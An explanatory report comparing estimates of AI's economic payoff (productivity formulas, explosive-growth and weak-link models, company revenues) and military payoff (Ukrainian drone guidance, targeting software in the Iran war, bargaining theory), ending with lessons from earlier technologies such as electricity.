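Participants in the experiment used AI through a simple chat window with few tools, so the results may understate what AI agents can do. But the experiment also gives a reason for caution, because some participants must have made the best models' work worse. On analytical and writing tasks, expert graders gave the best models more than 6 out of 7 when they worked alone, but gave people using AI about 4.3 however good their model was.

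### The main estimates on one scale

To compare estimates, an analyst has to convert them to the same unit. Firms usually respond to higher productivity by buying more equipment, which raises output per hour further. *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024), an article on estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), therefore multiplies total factor productivity gains by 1.5 to get labour productivity gains. Where necessary, the last column below divides labour productivity gains by 1.5 to get total factor productivity gains.

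Three of the rows come from work not yet described. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* (2024) estimates the effect on the United States. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) extends that work to the G7. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) makes one estimate from past technological revolutions and another from the task-based formula.

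| Estimate | Date | Published figure | Total factor productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 0.7% over ten years | 0.07 |
| Arnon | September 2025 | 1.5% by 2035 | 0.15 |
| *Miracle or Myth* | 2024 | 0.25–0.6 points a year | 0.25–0.6 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US and UK | October 2025 | 0.4–1.3 points a year, labour productivity | 0.3–0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel, past revolutions | June 2024 | 0.8–1.3 points a year, treated here as labour productivity | 0.5–0.9 |
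| Aghion and Bunel, task-based | June 2024 | 0.7 points a year | 0.7 |
| Merali | December 2025 | 20% over ten years | 1.8 |

Merali's estimate would fall to between 0.7 and 1.2 points a year with the correction above. Most of the other estimates lie between 0.25 and 0.9 points a year, which after ten years would add roughly $0.8 trillion to $2.8 trillion a year to a $30 trillion economy. Filippucci and colleagues cite estimates that computers and communications technology added 1 to 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth in the boom of the mid-1990s. Their own highest projection for AI, 1.3 points, falls within that range.

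Filippucci and colleagues estimate a larger payoff than Acemoglu, partly because they replace his 23 per cent with a forecast of how many firms will use AI in their core work. They expect 30 to 60 per cent of firms in the United States to do so by 2034, depending on whether AI spreads as slowly as electricity did or as fast as mobile phones did. They also assume that AI saves equipment and office space as well as labour, so they don't multiply the savings by labour's share of costs.

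The rough agreement among the estimates in the middle of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least four of the seven rows depend on the same grading of tasks, which Eloundou and colleagues did when GPT-4 was new.

### What the formula leaves out

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. Arnon acknowledges similar omissions, including new products, new kinds of work and AI's effect on innovation.

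A formula that starts from today's tasks cannot count work that nobody does yet. An economist listing the tasks of the American economy in 1900 would not have included flying passengers across the Atlantic. Leaving out research may matter even more. A firm that uses AI to draft a contract saves money on that contract, but a better battery designed with AI's help can improve every later car and telephone, including those made by firms that never use AI.

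Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out effects that would lower it. If AI makes software and accounting cheap, people spend more of their income on things that stay expensive, such as building work and personal care. Productivity improves slowly in those sectors, so as they come to make up more of the economy, they hold back its average growth. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*. *Miracle or Myth* accounts for it with a multi-sector model, but Acemoglu's simple multiplication cannot.

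Estimates of AI's economic payoff differ most in what they assume about its future abilities. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the spread arises because the low estimates consider only models such as GPT-4, while the high ones assume AGI. Firms have already replaced GPT-4 with much better models, so the lowest estimates describe outdated technology.

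### How automation could lead to explosive growth

The highest estimates assume that machines can do all the work, including making more machines. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define *explosive growth* as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 30 per cent, so recovering output lost in a disaster does not count.

In today's economy, the supply of workers limits growth. A haulage company can buy more lorries, but each needs a driver, and a country cannot double its drivers by investing more. If machines can drive, repair and build the lorries, investment expands the workforce too.

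Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, set out the simplest case, in which machines can replace people perfectly. Suppose 1,000 robots could build 500 more in a year. Their owners use 60 per cent of that capacity to build robots and the rest to make goods for people, and 50 robots wear out. The number of robots rises by 300 − 50 = 250, or 25 per cent, and keeps rising at that rate every year. If engineers also improve the robots so that each can build more, the growth rate also rises.

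Automated research adds a second loop. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A × K^β

where *K* is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and *A* is the level of technology. If β is 1, doubling the machines doubles output. Spending on research raises *A*, though by less and less because new ideas get harder to find. They use an estimate for the US economy by Bloom and colleagues (2020), in which 1 per cent more research effort eventually raises *A* by about 0.32 per cent. Doubling both machines and research effort would then multiply output by 2^1.32, or 2.5. Since output more than doubles, the economy can afford the next doubling sooner, and growth accelerates. This works as long as β is above 0.68, so it can survive some bottlenecks in production.

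Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could become explosive without any improvement in technology. They estimate that the hardware for an AI worker would cost about $15,000 if software became as efficient as the human brain. At that price, their model produces growth above 30 per cent a year when society invests at least a fifth of its income, which many countries already do. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison with the brain, and $15,000 would not cover a robot body for manual work.

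Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research. Automating research alone might not, because some parts of it may be hard to speed up. They also address the objection that land and other natural resources will run out. If resources receive 5 per cent of income and machines do everything else, the economy's steady growth rate equals technology's growth rate divided by 0.05. Technology that improves by 1 per cent a year then supports growth of 20 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent when machines and buildings receive a third of income. In this model, limited resources would stop growth from accelerating forever, but the economy would still grow faster than any large country ever has.

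A loop in which AI speeds up AI research could start inside AI companies, well before robots build factories. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) models whether this loop could sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. To do so, AI must take over more research tasks and also do each task with less computing power. Progress is limited if AI can do every task but runs too slowly to supply enough automated researchers, or if it runs efficiently but leaves some tasks to humans. Progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of simulations based on recent trends. Efficiency was usually the bottleneck, and existing estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten. The model leaves out the computing power needed to train models and run experiments, which could also slow the loop.

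Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against confidence in this figure, partly because it relies on growth models applied to conditions far outside those in which economists have tested them. Governments might also restrict AI, although Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that enough of them would cooperate for long enough.

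### Weak links

Suppose an insurance company has ten clerks who process claims and ten inspectors who visit damaged houses. Each group can handle 100 claims a week. AI then makes the clerks' work instant and free. The company still settles only 100 claims a week, because the inspectors cannot visit more houses. If all ten clerks retrain as inspectors, it can settle 200. After that, faster AI would add nothing until a machine could inspect houses too.

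Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to the whole economy. They call the tasks that limit output *weak links*. How much these tasks matter depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero the tasks are like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless. If AI makes some tasks unlimited and nothing else changes, then

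New output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where *s* is the automated tasks' share of the economy. Software is about 2 per cent of US output. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does half of all paid work, worth a third of the economy, without limit. The result depends greatly on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output |
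|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's main assumption) | just under 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 238% |

These figures hold the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the insurance company's clerks went home instead of retraining. If the people whose work AI took over moved to the remaining tasks and raised the output of those tasks by half, the gain in the first row would be nearly 80 per cent. The payoff therefore depends partly on how quickly people can change jobs, and governments have some influence over that.

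Jones and Tonetti simulate growth over time, with AI gradually automating both production and research. In one version, automation continues as it has in American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. No economy can have infinite income, so this result mainly shows that the model breaks down around then.

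The slow version is less certain than its basis in historical data suggests. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. From those answers, they estimated that machines in American business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum falls to 0.1 points. They describe their numbers as preliminary.

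In both Jones and Tonetti's model and Erdil and Besiroglu's, growth explodes once machines can do everything. The two pairs disagree mostly about how long the last human tasks will take to automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because its author thinks automation will come much sooner. Progress in mathematics or programming is weak evidence about the timing, since those tasks were never likely to be the last ones automated. Robots that could do an electrician's work at an electrician's wage would be much stronger evidence for the blog post's view.

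Weak links can also make AI more dangerous while they delay its benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that breaking a single link can damage the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software could add little to national income and still help a criminal disrupt the financial system.

### What the figures show so far

US productivity figures show no explosion yet. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, a November 2026 release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. That rise was at the low end of the range for the previous two years and about half the 4.2 per cent at which growth starts in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation. But it does not show whether Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year or the OECD's 0.6 is closer to the truth, because productivity growth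 varies by more than the difference between them for reasons unrelated to AI.

Software development offers better evidence, because programmers adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to *AI boosts worker productivity*, a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Downloads did not rise to match. Weak links would produce this pattern, since people still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade someone to use it. The two percentages differ by a factor of six, about the same as the gap between the savings per task that Merali and Acemoglu used in the formula. An analyst who measures how fast people finish a task may therefore estimate a far larger national gain than one who measures finished products.

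AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than productivity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year before, and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's November article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The Next Web reported the same month, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, that OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Their combined revenue is $108 billion at an annual rate, or about 0.4 per cent of a $30 trillion economy, although both companies also sell abroad.

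Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not what they gain from it. A law firm that pays $1 million for AI may save $5 million, or it may be trying out a tool it will drop next year. Investors who fund AI companies' losses are also, in effect, paying part of the customers' bill. If prices rose to cover all the costs, some uses that look worthwhile now would stop.

### Who captures the gains

A company's extra profit can be larger or smaller than the gain to its country. Suppose a company uses AI to save $10 million in wages and pays a foreign supplier $2 million for it. Its profit rises by $8 million. If competitors do the same and they all cut their prices, the extra profit disappears, but customers are $8 million better off and the country gains just as much. But if the workers who lost their jobs find no other work, the country produces the same goods as before and sends $2 million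 abroad, so it is $2 million poorer even if the company keeps the full $8 million.

A finance ministry has to consider what happens to displaced workers and where the AI suppliers are located, which a company's board can mostly ignore. The board has to consider whether competitors will achieve the same savings. For example, if every hospital uses the same scheduling software, care may improve across the country without any hospital group gaining an advantage over its rivals.

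If AI automates most work, the split of income between workers and owners becomes the larger issue. Trammell and Korinek find that labour's share of income would fall towards zero, because income from machines would grow much faster than income from work. Wages could still rise if people kept some skills that machines complemented, but they could fall if owners moved equipment from human workers to robots or if land became scarce. A government that depends on income tax and payroll contributions could lose revenue while national income grew rapidly, unless it changed what it taxed.

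Countries also gain different amounts from the same technology. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that finance, professional services and the other sectors most exposed to AI make up about 25 per cent of the US economy but only about 15 per cent of Japan's and Italy's. They also expect American firms to adopt AI faster, so they project at most 0.8 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year for Japan and Italy, compared with 1.3 for the United States and Britain. A country can benefit without AI companies of its own, but its firms need good access to the best models and staff who can use them.

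Ding and Dafoe's test also depends on gains relative to rivals. At those maximum rates, American output per hour would rise about 5 per cent relative to Japan's over ten years.

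## Estimating the military payoff

A country that uses AI to run its hospitals better gains even if every other country does the same, but its armed forces gain only if they improve relative to an opponent. If two armies both double the number of targets they can hit, neither is closer to winning and both lose more soldiers. An analyst therefore needs to know as much about the rival as about the home country.

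The military payoff is also harder to observe than the economic one. Statisticians measure national output every quarter, but armed forces show what they can do only in war, against an enemy who tries to deceive them. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that US Marines once got past an AI camera by crouching under cardboard boxes or disguising themselves as trees.

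Governments hide much of what happens, even in war. During the US-Israeli war with Iran in 2026, US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell the news site Al-Monitor (2026) how well it had worked. States have good reason to keep quiet, because showing off a capability that depends on surprise helps enemies counter it, as the political scientist Lindsay points out in *The More Dismal Science* (2024). The figures that do become public are often ones that an official or a company wanted people to hear.

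### A method in five steps

An analyst can still make a rough estimate by working through five steps.

1. Name one military function, such as finding submarines. "AI for the navy" is too broad to estimate.
2. Estimate how much AI improves that function, in a unit such as hits per hundred drones.
3. Estimate how long it will take to equip and train enough units to matter.
4. Work out how the rival will reply, by copying the technology, countering it or fighting in another way.
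5. Estimate how long the lead will last and what the armed forces could achieve in that time.

Small attack drones in Ukraine are a good example of AI's military payoff. A pilot steers the drone by radio, and the enemy jams the signal near the target. With AI guidance, the pilot picks the target before the drone enters the jammed area, and the drone flies the rest of the way on its own. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the US think tank CSIS, reports that AI guidance raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

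This example uses the midpoint of each range. Two hypothetical countries, A and B, each launch 10,000 drones a month and, without AI, each hit 1,500 targets a month. Country A then fits AI guidance to 10% of its drones in the first month, 20% in the second, and so on. Country B does the same, starting six months later.

| Month | A's hits | B's hits | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
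| 3 | 3,300 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 6 | 5,100 | 1,500 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 7,500 | 3,900 | 3,600 |
| 13 | 7,500 | 5,700 | 1,800 |
| 16 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 0 |

Over the whole period, A hits 36,000 more targets than B. When both sides equip their drones at the same pace, there is a short cut to this total:

Total lead = monthly gain once fully equipped × rival's delay = 6,000 × 6 = 36,000

If B starts six months late but equips its drones twice as fast, the total falls to 21,000. If both sides use smoke and decoys from the start, cutting the success rate of guided drones to 45 per cent, it falls to 18,000. From month 16, A has no lead, and each army hits the other five times as often as before.

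Each input needs checking. CSIS based its success rates on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, not on trials. It also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without AI, so AI guidance would only roughly double their success rate. A guided drone will probably hit a tank but may not hit where the armour is weakest, so counting hits overstates the number of tanks destroyed.

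Fielding AI-equipped drones also took time. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, out of nearly 2 million drones. At the rates above, and if all 2 million were attack drones, the AI would have raised total hits by only 2 per cent. Cost was not the obstacle, since CSIS priced one guidance module at $50 to $100. Adding a $100 module to a $500 drone lowers the cost per hit from about $3,300 to $800.

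Russia's response is harder to date. CSIS found that each side could copy the other's hardware within weeks but took longer to copy encrypted software. According to Trench Art, a site that covers the war, AI guidance spread widely on Ukraine's short-range drones in 2025 and on its larger fixed-wing drones in 2026. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that guide themselves, a technology it began developing in 2023. These are different kinds of drone, so the dates can't be compared exactly, but they suggest that Ukraine led by a year or two at most.

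Countermeasures also become less effective over time. In 2026 Russian guided bombs became much more accurate despite Ukrainian jamming (Militarnyi, *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, 2026). A defence ministry that estimates a lead once and relies on that estimate for five years will probably be wrong for most of that period.

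### What national security leaders told OpenAI

Drone guidance is a narrow use of AI, but in a February 2026 paper for OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues studied general systems that can plan, reason and do research. The 18 people they thank for speaking with them include a former national security adviser, a former deputy secretary of defence and the director of Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. No one they spoke with was confident of predicting AI's effects. Many thought the decisive question was whether armed forces could absorb the technology. One said leaders had enough information but lacked a "visceral belief" in it, which they could gain only by using AI themselves.

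Pruet and colleagues then describe three pathways by which AI could change relations between states and list the technical questions that matter most for each.

| Pathway | What is uncertain | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence and the use of force | When AI will speed up military science; how far it will lower the cost of cyber, chemical and biological attacks; what would make it better than people at strategy and negotiation | Whether current defence plans will work, and who can cause great harm |
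| Resources for national power | Whether computing becomes a decisive resource; how far the capacity to run AI determines growth and military strength; how much computing and research the key thresholds require; how costs will change | Which states can keep up, and whether laggards have reason to attack first |
| Understanding rivals | Whether AI can infer secrets from open information; how good its advice is under deception and time pressure; how much it shortens decisions; whether a data centre can make discoveries unobserved; how well AI can predict and shape behaviour | Whether states can keep secrets and avoid surprise or accidental escalation |

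Pruet and colleagues attach no probabilities to these questions, so a planner cannot calculate a payoff from the list. The list is more useful for deciding what to study. OpenAI sells the kind of AI that the paper treats as most important, which is a reason to look for answers from people who don't sell it.

Their submarine example, in which AI speeds up undersea sensing tenfold, belongs to the first pathway. Superconductors are one possible route to such progress. They carry electricity without resistance and can detect the slight magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, but they are awkward to use at sea because they need extreme cold. AI shows some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

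Faster science would not speed up every step. Suppose the research would take 30 years at the old pace, and a navy would then need 10 years to build sensors and spread them across an ocean. If AI cuts the research to 3 years but doesn't speed up building and deploying the sensors, the total falls from 40 years to 13. Research becomes ten times faster, but the whole project becomes only about three times faster. The submarines' owner would have longer to prepare than the tenfold figure suggests, but 13 years is still short for a fleet it expects to use for decades.

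### The argument for a decisive advantage

A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough for a state to defeat a rival, or dictate terms to it, before the rival can respond. The simplest argument that AI could provide one rests on speed and numbers. Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world's militaries* argues that an armed force will be able to run as many AI analysts as its computing power allows, so whoever uses them best will decide and act faster than the enemy can react. The article cites a 2025 exercise in which US Army operators approved AI-assisted strikes in under 30 seconds. That figure does not show whether they chose the right targets.

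Pruet and colleagues describe how a small difference in planning ability can have a sudden large effect. Suppose a general can move supplies through a port that looks safe to anyone who thinks fewer than six decisions ahead. An opponent whose AI plans eight decisions ahead can set a trap there. If the general's AI plans four ahead, improving it to five makes no difference, but improving it to six reveals the trap. More computing power could therefore bring no military benefit for a while and then a great deal at once. A weakness of this argument is that planning ahead also requires good information about the enemy. An AI that misjudges how many missiles the enemy has left will base its whole plan on that error, even if it plans eight decisions ahead.

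The most far-reaching claim about AI's military payoff assumes that AI will speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows. The leader might then find the enemy's submarines, break its codes and disable its air defences, all in a short time. But at present rivals match the best models within months, and few armed forces can put a new model into wide use that quickly.

### Organisation, doctrine and political will

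Many scholars of war doubt that better technology leads directly to victory. Lindsay, responding to economists at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, wrote that military power is "not a simple production function", meaning that a state cannot count on gaining more of it by adding data and computing. The United States had far more advanced forces than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but did not win decisively.

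Lindsay uses the *bargaining model of war* to explain part of the problem. In this model, two states can either divide something or fight over it. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting whoever wins. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 to war.

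AI then raises A's chance of winning to 85 per cent. If B knows this, the range rises to 75–95, and A gains about 25 without fighting. If A has kept the improvement secret, B will offer no more than 70 and A will accept no less than 75, so they fight.

AI could also reduce each side's losses in war by replacing soldiers with machines. If those losses fall from 10 to 2 in the original example, the range of acceptable deals narrows from 50–70 to 58–62, and a small misjudgement is enough to cause a war. Lindsay adds that fighting only with machines does not show that a state is willing to suffer for its aims, so its opponents may doubt its resolve and hold out.

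Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, stresses adoption. According to his *adoption-capacity theory*, as Steckler summarises it, how fast a military adopts a technology depends on both money and how much the military must reorganise. In the ChinaTalk interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs but the US government will be slow to use them, and that China might get the technology later but adopt it faster.

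Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, gives examples of slow adoption. The US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. In 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would deliver thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were a model that cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. But a small American firm, SpektreWorks, won a contract for a cheap attack drone in summer 2025, and US forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

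Steckler expects that an all-out war with China would remove most of the cultural and political barriers. But the United States could not quickly replace the drone parts it now buys from China. A country can therefore have better AI than its opponent and still enter a war with too few weapons that use it.

Numbers may matter more than quality. ScienceBlog describes a January 2026 RAND report that used a model from the First World War to show how 950 simple drones could beat a smaller, better force. In the best-known model of that period, Lanchester's square law, a force's strength equals the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. For 300 advanced drones to match 950 simple ones, each would have to be (950 ÷ 300)² ≈ 10 times as effective. Horowitz argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that almost any country can now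 get precise, partly autonomous weapons, which makes it harder for one country to stay far ahead.

These objections are strongest where thousands of people would have to work differently, as in an army that reorganises around drones. They are weaker where a small group could use the advantage alone, as when an intelligence agency learns to read an enemy's messages. An analyst judging a claim of decisive advantage can start by asking how many people would have to change what they do.

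### Evidence from Iran, Ukraine and cyber operations

The Iran war shows that making a process much faster can do little to improve its result. An intelligence official cited by Steckler said US forces could process fewer than 100 targets a day before AI, 1,000 with software that interprets images, and 5,000 after Palantir added the language model Claude to Maven. Palantir's chief technology officer claimed a larger gain, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. He said that 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026. Those figures, which come from the company that sells the software, would make each analyst at least 650 times as productive.

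The number of strikes is easier to check. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. At 5,000 a day, staff could have processed all of them in under three days. Something other than processing speed must have limited the campaign, perhaps the supply of aircraft and bombs or the number of targets worth hitting.

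CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the first day's total at more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before Maven. But planners can prepare a first day's targets long before a war, so the later pace is a better guide to what AI adds during the fighting. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures that Al-Monitor reported.

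None of these numbers measures whether the strikes achieved their purpose. Steckler judges that the attackers struggled to get favourable strategic results from the bombing, and compares it with the huge tonnage of bombs that the United States dropped on Vietnam. News organisations reported damage to civilian sites, which critics blamed on too much reliance on AI. To test that claim, investigators would need the error rate of similar strikes planned without AI.

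Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian deputy defence minister's statement that AI sorts more than 50,000 video streams from the front in Ukraine each month. This figure measures workload and does not show how many extra targets the army found. *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the drone forces' published daily count of Russian troops hit fell from 688 to 437 on 13 November 2026, when Russia attacked under fog. A success rate from clear weather therefore does not hold in all conditions, as the count dropped 36 per cent in a day.

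*How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, a page from the British defence institute RUSI, quotes a speaker on the podcast *The General and the Journalist*. The speaker attributes Ukraine's recent improvement partly to better use of drones but much more to combining them well with infantry and artillery. Attributing the whole improvement to AI would overestimate its military payoff.

Drone autonomy is changing quickly. In August 2026, Steckler wrote that all unmanned systems in Ukraine still needed at least one human pilot. By December, Kryzhanivska was reporting that some Russian designs could find, select and strike targets without an operator. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI may take the lead in battlefield decisions by 2027. Because this is a forecast, planners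 should not count it as an effect AI has already had on the war.

Most public evidence on AI in cyber operations shows what it can do in tests, such as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 was a forecast. Neither shows how much damage an attacker could do to a military network whose defenders also use AI to find and repair its flaws.

Suppose an attacker's AI finds 20 flaws in an air defence network and the defender's AI finds and repairs 18 of them. One of the remaining two may be enough to switch off the radar for a night, but once the attacker uses it, the defender can study the attack and fix the flaw. A cyber lead may therefore be worth a lot on the first night of a war and very little a month later, and nobody can demonstrate it beforehand without losing it. The RAND report on future warfare recommends resilience, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's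 *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). For an air force, that could mean practising how to fight with some of its networks down.

### Economic strength as a military payoff

Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic growth have often changed the balance of power more than any particular weapon. Their examples include the marine chronometer, an accurate ship's clock first built for commercial navigation. It let sailors work out how far east or west they were, which allowed European navies to reach countries that had been safe from them. A richer country can also pay for more ships and soldiers, and an enemy can't block that income with countermeasures such as jamming.

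This payoff usually arrives slowly. US defence spending is about $1 trillion a year, or roughly a thirtieth of a $30 trillion economy. If that share stays the same, the defence budget grows with the economy:

| AI's effect on the economy after ten years | Extra defence spending a year |
|---|---|
| 0.7% larger (Acemoglu) | $7 billion |
| $0.8 trillion larger (low end of the middle estimates) | $27 billion |
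| $2.8 trillion larger (high end of the middle estimates) | $93 billion |

Politicians can change military spending much faster than AI can. Steckler notes that President Trump asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for 2027. If Congress agreed, the one-year increase would be more than five times the largest figure in the table.

The gain relative to a rival also builds up slowly. If two economies start equal and one grows half a percentage point a year faster, it is 5 per cent larger after ten years and 28 per cent larger after fifty. With explosive growth of 30 per cent a year, the faster economy would need only three years to become twice the size of a rival growing by 3 per cent.

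A country with a larger economy still has to turn its wealth into military strength, and an AI boom can make that harder. Steckler reports that a company building unmanned ships competes for engines with data centre developers, who buy the same ones for their generators. Computing power may be easier to redirect. Pruet and colleagues propose that governments measure *compute mobilization latency*, the time between deciding to use a country's computing power for national purposes and having it ready. A country with twice its rival's computing power gains little in a two-week crisis if it needs three months to put that power to military use.

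## When comparison with earlier technologies is sound

Many estimates of AI's payoff rely on comparisons with earlier technologies. Arnon, for example, based the timetable for AI adoption on how quickly comparable technologies had spread. Leaders also make such comparisons, usually in a phrase such as "the new electricity" or "the new oil", and may settle on a policy before anyone has examined the comparison. A minister who compares AI to electricity will want to train engineers, while one who compares it to the atomic bomb will want secrecy and treaties.

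### Four conditions and the choice of cases

An earlier technology is a sound guide to AI when the comparison meets four conditions.

1. The same mechanism is at work. Factories gained slowly from electricity because their owners had to rebuild them. That history is relevant to AI if firms also have to reorganise before they benefit.
2. The outcome is the same. Electricity had its full effect on factory productivity in the 1920s, but the British navy was using radio intelligence against German submarines in the First World War. An admiral who planned by the factory date would have been years late.
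3. Nobody chose the cases because they succeeded. Someone who studies only steam, electricity and computers will conclude that every promising technology transforms the economy. The cases should include disappointments, such as supersonic airliners.
4. The forecaster adjusts for known differences and shows how much each adjustment changes the answer.

A *reference class* is the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. Suppose a hospital plans to replace its paper records with software. Its past software purchases took about a year each, while other hospitals took about four years to give up paper. The project belongs to both classes, so the managers could plan for one year or four, and they can't determine which class to use by averaging the cases more carefully.

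A popular chart about AI shows how much it matters which technologies are compared. The chart sets ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months, against apps such as Instagram, Spotify and Netflix, which took much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, object that social networks start slowly because they are of little use until other people join. Spotify at first admitted only people with invitations, and Netflix charged a subscription. Pokémon Go and Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, and Threads proved disappointing. ChatGPT apparently needed about another year to get from 100 million users to 200 million. The chart shows how quickly curious people will try a free app, but it is a poor guide to how quickly organizations will change the way they work, such as how an insurance company handles claims.

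### Electricity

Factories began using dynamos, which turn motion into electric current, in the 1870s. Early adopters often replaced the steam engine that drove a factory's shafts and belts with one large electric motor and changed nothing else, so they gained very little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Those gains also depended on other inventions, such as the steam turbine, which made central power stations practical. Pruet and colleagues suggest that organisations may now be using AI much as those early adopters used electricity.

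*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that electricity gave armed forces many separate improvements, most of them small. The French used searchlights during the siege of Paris in the Franco-Prussian War, and the US government bought 1,300 telephone sets for its forces in 1905. By 1914, about half the ships in the British battle fleet could each fire their guns together from a single trigger. Electricity also made civilian industry more productive, which helped countries make weapons.

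In 1904, Russian forces were the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but Russia's weak electrical industry kept them from taking full advantage of the technology. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. To check whether Russia was simply slow to adopt anything new, Ding and Dafoe also compare how the two countries adopted submarines, which have far fewer uses than electricity. The outcome differed from that for electricity, which supports their view that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them, though this evidence comes from only one pair of countries.

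The need to reorganise applies to AI as it did to earlier technologies. In testimony to the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Rinehart expected AI to meet the same obstacles that slowed electricity and tractors, and noted that American businesses still used it mainly in sectors that rely heavily on technology. AI's uses are also hard to foresee, as the computer's were. In the late 1940s a US Commerce Department survey estimated that about 100 mainframe computers would meet the whole country's needs.

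The cost of wiring a country does not apply to AI, because most firms can use it through computers and networks they already have. The fifty-year delay is also a poor guide to the timing of military effects, many of which came long before the 1920s.

### Inventing first or spreading widely

The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* explains Jeffrey Ding's argument that countries rise when they spread a general-purpose technology throughout their economies. If he is right, a country with millions of firms that use AI well could win without inventing anything. The older view, held by many scholars, is that a country becomes dominant by leading innovation in a few fast-growing industries, which implies that the country that invents the best AI should win.

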